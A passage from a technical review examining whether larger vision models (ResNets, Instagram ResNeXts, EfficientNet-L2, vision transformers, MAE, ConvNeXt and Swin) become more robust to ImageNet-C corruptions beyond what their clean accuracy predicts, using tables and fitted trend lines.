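The grids leave out ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so they cannot show directly whether the larger network beats the clean-accuracy trend. The closest substitute is ImageNet-V2, a test set of new images that other researchers collected by imitating the original procedure. Djolonga and colleagues tested 39 models and found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' rankings on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

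Across the nine ImageNet-21k cells, the larger network reduced errors by an average of 16.2% on ImageNet-C and 13.9% on ImageNet-V2. On JFT, the average reduction was 18.9% on both benchmarks. The difference in favour of ImageNet-C was clearest with the most data and the longest training, where errors fell by 28% on ImageNet-C and 18% on ImageNet-V2 for ImageNet-21k, and by 27% and 24% for JFT.

Equal percentages still favour ImageNet-C, because it is the harder test. If an accuracy $p$ changes slightly, the relative change in the error $e=1-p$ is

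$$\frac{\Delta e}{e}\approx -p\,\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}(p)$$

The same rise in logit therefore removes a larger share of the errors on an easier test. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, reports that accuracy usually falls by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2, far less than the 37 points ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet-C. If the slope between the two tests were 1, the larger network's percentage reduction in errors would be clearly smaller on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-V2, but it isn't.

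This moderately supports the strong form of the claim about scale. A steeper slope would explain the same numbers without any special effect of size, and ImageNet-V2 is only a proxy for clean accuracy.

To investigate why the larger network did better, Djolonga and colleagues pasted objects onto plain backgrounds and varied their position, size and angle. After pretraining on 1.3 million ImageNet-21k images, ResNet-50 kept 53% of its upright accuracy when objects were turned by 100 degrees, and ResNet-101x3 kept 51%. After pretraining on 13 million images, they kept 54% and 63% respectively. Rotation is not one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, but here too the larger network's size helped only with more pretraining data.

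### "Disproportionate" gains and redundant tests

Djolonga and colleagues write that more data and larger models "disproportionately" improve accuracy on shifted images, while accuracy on the ImageNet validation set improves only marginally. Yet they conclude from their analysis of the 39 models that most robustness tests add little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. These findings seem to conflict, because robustness tests might be expected to add much more information if scale helps so much more on shifted images.

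The analysis used 23 measures, including the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and their mean. Djolonga and colleagues sorted the models into 12 groups by training method and data, such as ordinary EfficientNets or ResNets pretrained on JFT. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a model's group from its ImageNet accuracy, and checked how much the predictions improved when they added other scores. Tests based on video or on separately collected photographs improved them most, and the ImageNet-C mean ranked 13th of the 23. The models' rankings on ImageNet and ImageNet-C were also closely correlated (0.93).

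Both results are compatible with a large effect of scale. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, not on the distances between them, so the two rankings would agree perfectly if each larger model gained two points on clean images and eight on corrupted ones. The guessing task is to identify a model's group, and the groups contain models of different sizes. The ordinary EfficientNets, for example, run from B0 to B5. A test could therefore separate small models from large ones very well and still give little help in telling the groups apart.

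Corruption accuracy can also improve "disproportionately" with scale without any effective robustness. Along an ordinary trend, it can rise almost twice as much as clean accuracy, and clean accuracy can predict almost all of that gain.

Djolonga and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict each robustness measure from ImageNet accuracy. The deviations from these lines had one statistically significant pattern in common across the measures. This pattern could reflect an effect of scale beyond clean accuracy, but curved trends would also produce a shared pattern, since a straight line fitted to a curve misses in similar places on every test.

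### Test resolution

Djolonga and colleagues also tested trained networks at eight resolutions, from 64 to 768 pixels. Networks are usually trained on random crops of each picture but tested on a central crop, so objects appear at different sizes in training and testing. FixRes corrects this by briefly fine-tuning the network on images prepared as they are for testing, usually at a higher resolution.

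FixRes barely changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Together with a better test resolution, it brought large gains on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because ResNets mislabel them, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses. Djolonga and colleagues attribute a pattern of small gains on clean images and large gains on shifted images to scale. Here the same pattern appeared without added parameters.

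On ImageNet-C, by contrast, the best test resolution was often the one used in training, and FixRes rarely made a difference. The standard ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them adds no detail.

On the two video tests, higher resolution helped small ResNets and EfficientNets but not the larger ones. Part of the larger networks' lead on video at a low fixed resolution may therefore come from how the images were prepared. Djolonga and colleagues picked the best resolution after seeing the test results, so these gains are somewhat overstated.

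### ResNeXt networks trained on Instagram images

Facebook released four ResNeXt-101 networks that it had pretrained on Instagram images, with user tags as noisy labels, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The four differ only in width, and the largest has 829 million parameters. Orhan tested them on ImageNet-C, along with a network that had the same architecture as the narrowest of the four but was trained only on ImageNet.

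The first row of the table is the network trained only on ImageNet. The parameter counts for the two middle widths are approximate. The last two columns are estimates from mCE, using the same conversion as for the 2019 networks.

| Network and pretraining | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Corruption accuracy (%) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×8d, ImageNet only | 88 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 91.1 | 47 | 4.3 |
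| 32×8d, Instagram | 88 | 82.2 | 51.7 | 65.6 | 59 | 3.2 |
| 32×16d, Instagram | 190 | 84.2 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 61 | 3.3 |
| 32×32d, Instagram | 470 | 85.1 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 63 | 3.4 |
| 32×48d, Instagram | 829 | 85.4 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 64 | 3.3 |

Adding the Instagram images lowered mCE by 14.9 points with no change in architecture. Making the network more than nine times larger lowered it by another 6.0 points. Each increase in width lowered mCE, so the series supports the weak form of the claim up to 829 million parameters. However, corruption accuracy rose by only about five points per tenfold increase in parameters, half the rate between the two DenseNets of 2019.

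The strong form has less support. If corruption divided the odds of a correct classification by the same factor for the widest network as for the narrowest Instagram network, the widest network's corruption accuracy would be about 65%. The estimate is 64%, so clean accuracy accounts for the whole gain from width. The extra data raised corruption accuracy by more than clean accuracy predicts. For the 32×8d network, the predicted corruption accuracy is 52% and the estimate is 59%.

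The raw error rates support the same conclusion without any assumption about odds. Going from ImageNet to Instagram cut clean error by 14% and mCE by 22%. Going from the narrowest to the widest network cut clean error by 18% and mCE by only 12%.

Orhan concludes that the gains on ImageNet-C "far outpace" those on clean images. He compares the Instagram networks with the ImageNet-only one, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of data. Relative mCE falls steadily as width increases, from 65.6 to 61.8, but it can do so along an ordinary trend.

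These results are consistent with the finding that size and data reinforce each other, because every Instagram network had an enormous training set. Orhan puts it at about a billion images and *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) puts it at 3.5 billion, but the comparison between widths doesn't depend on the exact number. The source of the images may also matter, since photographs shared on Instagram probably include many that are blurred, filtered or heavily compressed.

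Orhan's table also lists the ResNeXt-101 in the original 2019 measurements as the 64×4d version, which has about 84 million parameters. The ImageNet-only 32×8d network is almost the same size, so parameter count cannot explain why its mCE is more than four points higher.

### EfficientNet-L2 and Noisy Student

Xie and colleagues reported an mCE of 28.3 for EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network with 480 million parameters. The previous best was 45.7, from the widest Instagram ResNeXt. To get this result, they combined a larger EfficientNet with a new training method called Noisy Student.

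The first teacher is an EfficientNet-B7 trained on ImageNet. It labels images from JFT, whose own labels Xie and colleagues ignore. They keep the images it labels confidently and balance the classes, which leaves 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct. A student network learns from these images and ImageNet under three kinds of noise: strong RandAugment distortions of the images, random removal of signals inside the network, and random skipping of whole layers. The teacher labels undistorted images, so the student has to match those labels on distorted versions. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round. The record network came from three rounds, all with L2 as the student.

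Noisy Student confounds size with training by design, because it requires a student at least as large as its teacher. Xie and colleagues separate the two on clean images. Going from EfficientNet-B7, with 66 million parameters, to L2 raised accuracy from 85.0% to 85.5%, and Noisy Student raised it to 88.4%. Their ImageNet-C table has no entry for B7, so it shows the effect of Noisy Student training on L2 but not the effect of size.

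| Network | ImageNet-C image size (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 224 | 85.5 | 62.6 | 47.5 | 3.5 |
| with Noisy Student | 224 | 88.4 | 76.5 | 30.0 | 2.3 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 299 | 85.5 | 66.6 | 42.5 | 3.0 |
| with Noisy Student | 299 | 88.4 | 77.8 | 28.3 | 2.2 |

At 224 pixels, Noisy Student training raised L2's corruption accuracy by 13.9 points without adding parameters. If corruption accuracy rises one point for each point of clean accuracy, the gain in clean accuracy accounts for about six of those points, and the other eight are additional robustness. The training changes the images, labels and noise together, so this comparison cannot show which of them produced the eight points. RandAugment probably contributed, because its distortions include brightness and contrast changes, which are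 also ImageNet-C corruptions.

A larger network may still have been necessary for a gain this large. Xie and colleagues also applied one round of Noisy Student to the EfficientNets from B0 to B7, with teacher and student the same size, and clean accuracy rose by only about 0.8 points at every size. L2 gained 2.9 points after three rounds with much more unlabelled data per step, so capacity is only one possible reason for its larger gain.

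Without Noisy Student, L2 is no more robust than the widest Instagram ResNeXt. The two have almost the same clean accuracy, and L2's mCE at 224 pixels is 47.5, compared with 45.7 for the ResNeXt. L2 has fewer parameters and was trained without Instagram images, so a model can reach this level of robustness without a huge web dataset.

The record mCE of 28.3 also benefits slightly from resolution. On the 224-pixel files used for the ResNeXt, which scored 45.7, L2 with Noisy Student scores 30.0. For L2 with ordinary training, using the 299-pixel version of ImageNet-C, which preserves more detail, lowered mCE by 5.0 points, almost as much as the ninefold increase in size did for the Instagram ResNeXts.

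## ResNets and vision transformers compared from 23 to 965 million parameters

Every network in the experiments so far was convolutional. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that vision transformers can match or beat the best convolutional networks on clean images if they first train on enough other data. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from examples, so extra parameters might affect its robustness differently.

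*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) tested ResNets and vision transformers on ImageNet-C, using models that other groups had already trained. The ResNets, in five sizes, came from *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019), and the transformers came from Dosovitskiy and colleagues.

### Twenty-nine models on three datasets

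The ResNet names again give depth and width. The transformers come in three sizes: Base (12 layers), Large (24) and Huge (32). The number after the slash in their names is the patch size, so ViT-L/16 is the Large model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

Each design has up to three versions, pretrained on ordinary ImageNet (ImageNet-1k), the ten times larger ImageNet-21k, or the still larger JFT. All versions were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The table gives clean accuracy followed by corruption accuracy.

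| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-1k (%) | ImageNet-21k (%) | JFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | 23 | 76.8 / 46.1 | 80.1 / 53.0 | 79.0 / 51.3 |
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 | 78.0 / 50.2 | 82.4 / 58.1 | 81.6 / 59.0 |
| ResNet-50x3 | 207 | 80.0 / 51.1 | 84.1 / 59.9 | 84.9 / 64.2 |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 | 80.3 / 53.4 | 84.5 / 63.1 | 86.3 / 69.2 |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 | 80.4 / 54.5 | 84.8 / 65.3 | 87.3 / 73.4 |
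| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 73.4 / 48.8 | 81.3 / 62.8 | 80.7 / 62.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 307 | 71.2 / 47.7 | 81.0 / 65.1 | 84.4 / 70.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 77.9 / 52.2 | 84.0 / 65.8 | 84.1 / 67.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 76.5 / 49.3 | 85.1 / 70.0 | 87.1 / 76.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | none | 85.1 / 71.1 | 88.3 / 78.7 |

Bhojanapalli and colleagues include the four spare corruption types, so these corruption accuracies are averages over 95 altered copies of the validation set instead of the usual 75. The accuracies therefore cannot be compared directly with those from the earlier experiments or converted to mCE. Most of the models also take images of 384 by 384 pixels instead of the usual 224 by 224.

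### Larger transformers do worse with little data

With ImageNet-1k alone, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 lowers corruption accuracy from 52.2% to 49.3%, although the larger model has more than three times as many parameters. With 32-pixel patches, the drop is smaller, from 48.8% to 47.7%. With ImageNet-21k, accuracy instead rises with size, from 65.8% for B/16 to 70.0% for L/16 and 71.1% for H/14. The gains are larger with JFT, where the same three models reach 67.7%, 76.1% and 78.7%.

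Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found this reversal on clean images. Their Large models did worse than their Base models on ImageNet-1k, even after the team tuned three settings that limit overfitting. They attribute this to transformers' lack of built-in assumptions, which only a lot of data can make up for. Later training recipes have made large transformers workable on ImageNet-1k, so the reversal comes from this training recipe rather than from transformers in general.

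The trend with size never reverses for the ResNets, but they too gain more from size when trained on more data. From the smallest ResNet to the largest, corruption accuracy rises by 8 points with ImageNet-1k, 12 with ImageNet-21k and 22 with JFT. Djolonga and colleagues found the same interaction between model size and data with two ResNets, and here it holds over a 42-fold range of sizes.

A model can also be too small for its data. ResNet-50x1 has lower corruption accuracy after pretraining on JFT (51.3%) than after ImageNet-21k (53.0%), and its clean accuracy is also lower. Kolesnikov and colleagues noticed the drop in clean accuracy and warned that someone who tested only this network might conclude that more data does not help.

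Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that transformers trained on little data are less robust than ResNets of comparable size. That is true of ViT-L/16, which is less robust than both ResNet-50x3 and ResNet-101x3. But ViT-B/16 has higher corruption accuracy on ImageNet-1k than ResNet-50x3, which has more than twice as many parameters.

### A trend line through the ResNets

Bhojanapalli and colleagues observe that accuracy on clean images generally predicts the order of the models on corrupted ones, but they do not fit a trend. The following fit is a separate calculation from their published figures. It uses ordinary least squares on the logits of the 15 ResNets and gives

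$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}})=1.474\;\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}})-1.923$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.966. The ResNets typically miss the line by about 1.5 percentage points.

ViT-L/16 with JFT pretraining, for example, has a clean accuracy of 87.13%, or odds of 6.77 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, 1.912. Multiplying it by 1.474 and subtracting 1.923 gives 0.896, which corresponds to a corruption accuracy of 71.0% on the trend line. The measured corruption accuracy is 76.1%, so the model's effective robustness, its height above the trend line, is 5.1 points.

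The next table gives the same distance for every model.

| Model | ImageNet-1k (points) | ImageNet-21k (points) | JFT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-101x1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +2.2 |
| ResNet-50x3 | −1.9 | −3.1 | −0.9 |
| ResNet-101x3 | −0.3 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-152x4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | +9.3 | +6.8 | +8.1 |
| ViT-L/32 | +12.1 | +9.6 | +7.2 |
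| ViT-B/16 | +3.8 | +3.1 | +4.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | +3.9 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | +5.5 | +4.5 |

Some of these distances depend on extending the line beyond the ResNets' range of clean accuracy. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 on ImageNet-1k have clean accuracies well below that of the weakest ResNet, so their large distances are the least certain. ViT-H/14 with JFT has a clean accuracy slightly above that of the strongest ResNet.

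The fitted slope is clearly steeper than the slope of 1 assumed in earlier results, with a standard error of only about 0.08. This matters for those results because the choice of slope changes estimates of effective robustness. The largest JFT ResNet has 1.9 points of effective robustness relative to the fitted line, but would appear to have more than 9 relative to a line of slope 1 drawn through the smallest ImageNet-1k ResNet.

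The larger DenseNet and ResNeXt of 2019 each beat a slope-1 prediction by about two points. A slope of 1.474 reduces both margins to less than one point. That slope may not apply exactly to the 2019 networks, because the two sets of networks differ in resolution, training and the list of corruptions. But the smaller margins weaken one of the better pieces of early evidence that larger networks gain robustness beyond their gains in clean accuracy.

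### Depth and width in the ResNets

Among the ResNets, distance from the line does not rise steadily with parameter count. Averaged over the three datasets, it is 0.1 points for the smallest network and 1.0 for the largest, with a low of −2.0 for ResNet-50x3, which is between them in size. The line may already account for part of the effect of size.

The amount of data also doesn't move the ResNets far from the line. Their average distance from it is zero with ImageNet-1k, −0.9 points with ImageNet-21k and +0.8 points with JFT. JFT raises the corruption accuracy of ResNet-152x4 by nearly 19 points, but the model's higher clean accuracy predicts almost all of that gain.

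Tripling a network's width moves it down relative to the trend line in all six available comparisons, by 1.8 points on average, even though the parameter count grows roughly ninefold. Going from 50 to 101 layers only doubles the count, yet it moves the network up in five of six comparisons, by 1.3 points on average. Corruption accuracy itself rises in every comparison, but with extra width it rises by less than the trend predicts from the gain in clean accuracy.

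The ResNeXts pretrained on Instagram images fit this pattern, since they also differ only in width. If the slope of 1.474 applies to them, the widest model's corruption accuracy is about three points lower than predicted from the narrowest. Parameter count alone may therefore be too coarse to predict effective robustness. However, the six comparisons reuse the same few networks, so they are not fully independent.

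Kolesnikov and colleagues replaced batch normalization in these ResNets with group normalization, which rescales signals using only the current image and so needs no stored averages. Batch normalization therefore cannot explain differences between these ResNets.

### Transformers above the line

All 14 transformers lie above the ResNet line. The eight with 16- or 14-pixel patches are 3.1 to 5.5 points above it, and those with 32-pixel patches are further above it.

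The choice of line changes these distances by about a point. A line through the smallest and largest ImageNet-1k ResNets has a slope of 1.56. Measured from this line, ViT-B/16, L/16 and H/14 are 3.6, 3.8 and 3.1 points above the trend on JFT, and 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 points above it on ImageNet-21k. The transformers still have an advantage, and on ImageNet-21k it still grows with model size.

Size has a much weaker effect than the change of design. On ImageNet-21k, effective robustness rises from 3.1 points for B/16 to 4.4 for L/16 and 5.5 for H/14, which supports the strong form of the claim about scale. On JFT it goes from 4.6 to 5.1 and back to 4.5, so a ResNet with the same rise in clean accuracy would have shown nearly all of the 11-point gain in corruption accuracy. Including the models with 32-pixel patches, the Large transformer has higher effective robustness than the Base in five of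 six comparisons, though one of these differences is negligible, and the average gain is about one point.

The same calculation explains the reversal on ImageNet-1k. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 lie 3.8 and 3.9 points above the line, so the larger model's lower clean accuracy accounts for how much worse it does than the smaller one on corrupted images. Overfitting made it less accurate in general, but not especially sensitive to corruption.

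### Do transformers scale better than ResNets?

Bhojanapalli and colleagues plot error against parameter count for the JFT models. They conclude that transformers gain more robustness from size than ResNets do, and suggest that the gap will widen as models grow.

By a rough estimate from the published accuracies, corruption error falls 38% per tenfold increase in parameters between ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, and 31% between the smallest and largest ResNets. Clean error also falls slightly faster for the transformers, by 30% compared with 27%. With ImageNet-21k, the rates for corruption error are nearly equal, at 18% and 17%.

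Differences in training length inflate the transformers' rate on JFT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 for 7 passes through the data. They list two versions of ViT-L/16, one trained for 7 passes with 86.3% clean accuracy and one trained for 14 passes with 87.1%. The ViT-L/16 that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested matches the 87.1% figure, so longer training probably accounts for 0.8 of the three points of clean accuracy between B/16 and L/16. Going by the trend, it would also account for about two of the eight points on corrupted images. ViT-H/14 was also trained for 14 passes, so training length does not affect its comparison with L/16.

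Lower corruption error at the same parameter count is also different from lower corruption error at the same clean accuracy. From the smallest to the largest ResNet on JFT, the logit of corruption accuracy rises 1.60 times as fast as the logit of clean accuracy. The ratio is also 1.60 between ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14. The two families therefore follow parallel lines as they grow, with the transformers starting higher, and these models give little reason to expect the gap between the lines to widen.

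*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* breaks down a similar comparison by severity. Its failure rates are lower than ordinary ImageNet-C error rates, so only comparisons within the study are meaningful. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/32, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k and tested at 384 pixels, the failure rate falls from 8.7% to 7.7% at the mildest severity and from 52.1% to 46.1% at the worst. Both are relative reductions of about 11.5%, and the reductions at the three severities in between are 11 to 15%, so the larger transformer's benefit is fairly even across severities.

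### Pairs with the same clean accuracy

Some of the models happen to have almost identical clean accuracies. Comparing them requires no trend line.

| Models compared | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, both ImageNet-21k | 307 and 632 | 85.1 and 85.1 | 70.0 and 71.1 |
| ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32, both ImageNet-21k | 86 and 307 | 81.3 and 81.0 | 62.8 and 65.1 |
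| ResNet-50x1 on ImageNet-21k and ResNet-152x4 on ImageNet-1k | 23 and 965 | 80.1 and 80.4 | 53.0 and 54.5 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k and on JFT | 86 and 86 | 84.0 and 84.1 | 65.8 and 67.7 |
| ResNet-50x3 and ViT-B/16, both ImageNet-21k | 207 and 86 | 84.1 and 84.0 | 59.9 and 65.8 |
| ResNet-152x4 and ViT-L/16, both JFT | 965 and 307 | 87.3 and 87.1 | 73.4 and 76.1 |

Doubling the size of the transformer from L/16 to H/14 raises accuracy by 1.1 points on corrupted images but not on clean ones. Some of that gain may come from H/14's smaller patches. The two models with 32-pixel patches differ in size but not in patch size, and the larger one scores 2.3 points higher on corrupted images despite slightly lower clean accuracy. This is the best evidence in the study that size can improve robustness independently of clean accuracy.

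The effect appears smaller in the ResNet pair. ResNet-152x4 has 42 times as many parameters as ResNet-50x1 but was pretrained on a tenth as many images. Its corruption accuracy is 1.5 points higher, and its small lead in clean accuracy explains about half of that difference.

ViT-B/16 gains 1.9 points on corrupted images when it is pretrained on JFT instead of ImageNet-21k, while its results on clean images barely change. The gain is comparable to that from doubling the size of a transformer.

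The difference between designs is larger than any of these. In both pairs that compare a transformer with a ResNet, the transformer has higher corruption accuracy with less than half the parameters. ViT-B/16 leads ResNet-50x3 by six points, which is more than the typical gap because ResNet-50x3 is the ResNet furthest below the line. ViT-L/16 leads ResNet-152x4, which is above the line, by 2.7 points.

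### Attention, training recipe or patch size

The two designs were also trained differently. On JFT, the ResNets made 40 passes through the data and the transformers made 7 or 14. On ImageNet-1k, the ResNets made 90 passes and the transformers made 300. The optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, also differed. Paul and Chen (2021) mention in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* that only the transformers used dropout, which switches off random signals during training. Dropout probably doesn't explain the transformers' lead, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues turned it off for JFT, where the transformers do at least as well relative to the line as on ImageNet-21k.

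Paul and Chen confirmed the gap between designs on the standard 15 corruptions. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-L/16 had an mCE of 45.5 and ResNet-101x3 had 58.3. Their clean accuracies were within half a point, and the transformer had fewer parameters. At the highest severity, the transformers did better on every corruption type except contrast, an exception Paul and Chen leave unexplained. They credit the transformers' lead partly to attention, but because they used the same published families of models, they could not rule out the training recipe as a cause.

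*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs? (2021)* criticises such comparisons because the models differ in data, size and training method as well as design. With a common training setup, transformers kept their advantage on ImageNet-C, which the study attributes to self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers? (2022)* borrows several design elements for convolutional networks, without adding attention, and reports that they match or outperform transformers on shifted images. Both results are consistent with an advantage that comes from the architecture, but the second suggests that attention isn't necessary for it.

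Transformers also did better in two studies that used other training data. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models (2025)* compares CLIP models, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. The transformers did much better than the ResNets trained on the same data, on both clean and corrupted images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations (2026)* measures how much a model's internal description of an image can change when the image is altered, and finds transformers generally more stable. In that study, the effect of model size depended on the pretraining method.

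Patch size also has a large effect. On JFT, replacing the 32-pixel patches of ViT-B/32 with 16-pixel ones raises corruption accuracy by 4.9 points but takes about four times the computation per image. Clean accuracy rises by more than the ResNet trend predicts for that gain, so B/16 is closer to the ResNet line than B/32 is. Larger patches therefore give higher corruption accuracy relative to clean accuracy, but lower accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

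ViT-L/32 and ViT-B/16 made the same number of passes over JFT in pretraining, used similar amounts of computation and reached similar clean accuracies. L/32 is 3.2 points better on corrupted images, but it has larger patches as well as more parameters, so parameter count may not explain the whole difference.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision (2025)* found a similar effect of patches in a much larger sample. It compared the rankings of 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet images before and after adding Gaussian noise. Models with larger patches tended to move up, models with higher input resolution tended to move down, and both factors mattered more than model size. A plausible reason larger patches help is that a 32-pixel patch contains 1,024 pixels, four times as many as a 16-pixel patch, so the first layer can average out more of the noise. This would not explain an advantage on blur or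 fog. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found no consistent benefit from either patch size across six areas of application.

Another possible explanation is that some models rely more on shape, which should help because corruption often destroys fine texture and leaves outlines visible. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested the models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all six comparisons, the transformer with 32-pixel patches chose the shape more often than its 16-pixel counterpart. But the JFT version of ResNet-152x4 chose shape most often of all the models, at 67%, and it lies only 1.9 points above the line.

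Differences in resolution could hide some of the effect of size. Kolesnikov and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-152x4 at 480 pixels and their smaller ResNets at 384, and ViT-H/14 uses a different resolution again. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found lower robustness at higher resolution in all six application areas. If that holds here, the largest ResNet would have done slightly better at 384 pixels.

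### One training run per model

Each of the 29 results comes from a single trained model. Clean accuracy varies little between repeated runs. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need (2021)* fine-tuned pretrained models on ImageNet with 50 random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs were about half a point apart. These runs shared the same pretraining, so the figures exclude any variation from repeating it.

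Corruption accuracy can vary much more than clean accuracy when only the seed changes. *Suppress and Diversify (2026)* trained a ResNet-18 eight times with the same robustness method and different seeds. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, while corruption accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of one point. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning (2020)* describes a general problem in which models that perform equally well on ordinary tests can differ on harder ones because of arbitrary choices such as the seed.

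If the models of Bhojanapalli and colleagues vary as much as that ResNet-18, the difference between any two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Chance could then easily explain both the 1.1-point lead of ViT-H/14 over ViT-L/16 at equal clean accuracy and the average gain of about one point from Base to Large. The 2.9-point loss from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-1k is about twice that standard deviation, and the matching losses on clean images and with larger patches make it more credible. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between transformers and ResNets, since every transformer lies at least three points above the line on all three datasets.

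## Larger models trained on the same ImageNet images

Under the older training recipe, ViT-L did worse than ViT-B when both were trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Newer recipes fixed this problem, so researchers can make a transformer seven times larger without adding training images. If corruption error then falls, the cause must be the larger network or some change in how it is trained.

### Masked autoencoders from 86 to 632 million parameters

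He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, pretrained vision transformers without labels. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides a random 75% of an image's patches and learns to fill them in. If the image has 196 patches, the main network, the encoder, processes only the 49 visible ones. A smaller network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the missing patches, and training reduces the mean squared error of those predictions. With so many patches missing, the model can't fill the gaps only by extending nearby lines and colours. After 1,600 passes through ImageNet-1k, the researchers discarded the decoder and fine-tuned the encoder on the same images with their labels.

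They also trained the same three transformers with labels from the start. The table compares the two families.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | MAE clean accuracy (%) | MAE mCE | Supervised clean accuracy (%) | Supervised mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 83.6 | 51.7 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| ViT-L | 304 | 85.9 | 41.8 | 82.6 | 42.3 |
| ViT-H | 632 | 86.9 | 33.8 | 83.1 | 41.3 |
| ViT-H at 448 pixels | 632 | 87.8 | 36.8 | none | none |

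At the standard resolution of 224 pixels, mCE fell with each increase in size in both families, which supports the weak form of the claim about scale. It fell by 17.9 points from ViT-B to ViT-H in the MAE models. In the Instagram ResNeXts, it fell by only 6.0 points over a slightly larger increase in size, although they had far more training images.

Kaiming He and colleagues write that supervised training performs much worse than MAE on altered images. On ImageNet-C, that is true only of the largest model. The supervised ViT-B has a clearly lower mCE than the MAE ViT-B, despite its lower clean accuracy, and the two ViT-L models have almost the same mCE. *MultiMAE* (2022) confirms that MAE does poorly on corrupted images at the ViT-B size. Among five training methods, MAE had the highest mCE, at 51.6, even though it tied for the highest clean accuracy, at 83.3%.

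This weak start matters when judging whether the steep improvement supports the strong form of the claim. The trend slope of 1.474, fitted earlier to ResNets, gives a rough prediction of corruption accuracy, which is again estimated from mCE. Starting from the MAE ViT-B, the trend predicts about 68% for the MAE ViT-H. The estimate is 73%, so within this family robustness rises faster than clean accuracy predicts. But if the trend starts from the supervised ViT-B, the MAE models fall about 8, 5 and 2 points below it, from smallest to largest. Larger size seems to remove a weakness of small MAE models, but it does not make the largest one unusually robust for its accuracy.

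Learning to fill in missing patches may not prepare a model well for noise and blur. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned MAE still correctly classified 60.8% of images from a selection of ImageNet classes after losing 90% of the patches it attended to most. The model therefore tolerates missing patches well, but ImageNet-C damages the whole image.

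Raising the resolution from 224 to 448 pixels increased ViT-H's clean accuracy by 0.9 points but also raised its mCE by 3.0. He and colleagues note that larger images helped on every altered test set except ImageNet-C. Comparing ViT-B at 224 pixels with ViT-H at 448 would therefore underestimate the benefit of model size. ViT-H also differs from the smaller models in having slightly smaller patches.

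### ConvNeXt and Swin at matched sizes

Swin is a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows, shifts the windows between layers, and progressively merges patches. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started from a ResNet and adopted Swin's design choices one at a time, but left out attention. The result, ConvNeXt, is a purely convolutional network with 7 by 7 filters. Both models come in sizes from Tiny to Large, with nearly equal parameter counts at each size and similar training recipes.

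Liu, Mao and colleagues report mCE for the Tiny and Base models. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds the other sizes in its ARES-Bench benchmark. It reports 100 minus the mCE, so the table gives its figures converted back to mCE. The two studies agree exactly on both Base models, so combining their figures should be safe.

| Size | Parameters (millions) | ConvNeXt clean accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt mCE | Swin clean accuracy (%) | Swin mCE |
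|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 29 and 28 | 82.1 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 62.0 |
| Small | 50 | 83.2 | 49.5 | 83.2 | 54.9 |
| Base | 89 and 88 | 83.8 | 46.8 | 83.4 | 54.4 |
| Large | 198 | 84.3 | 44.6 | none | none |

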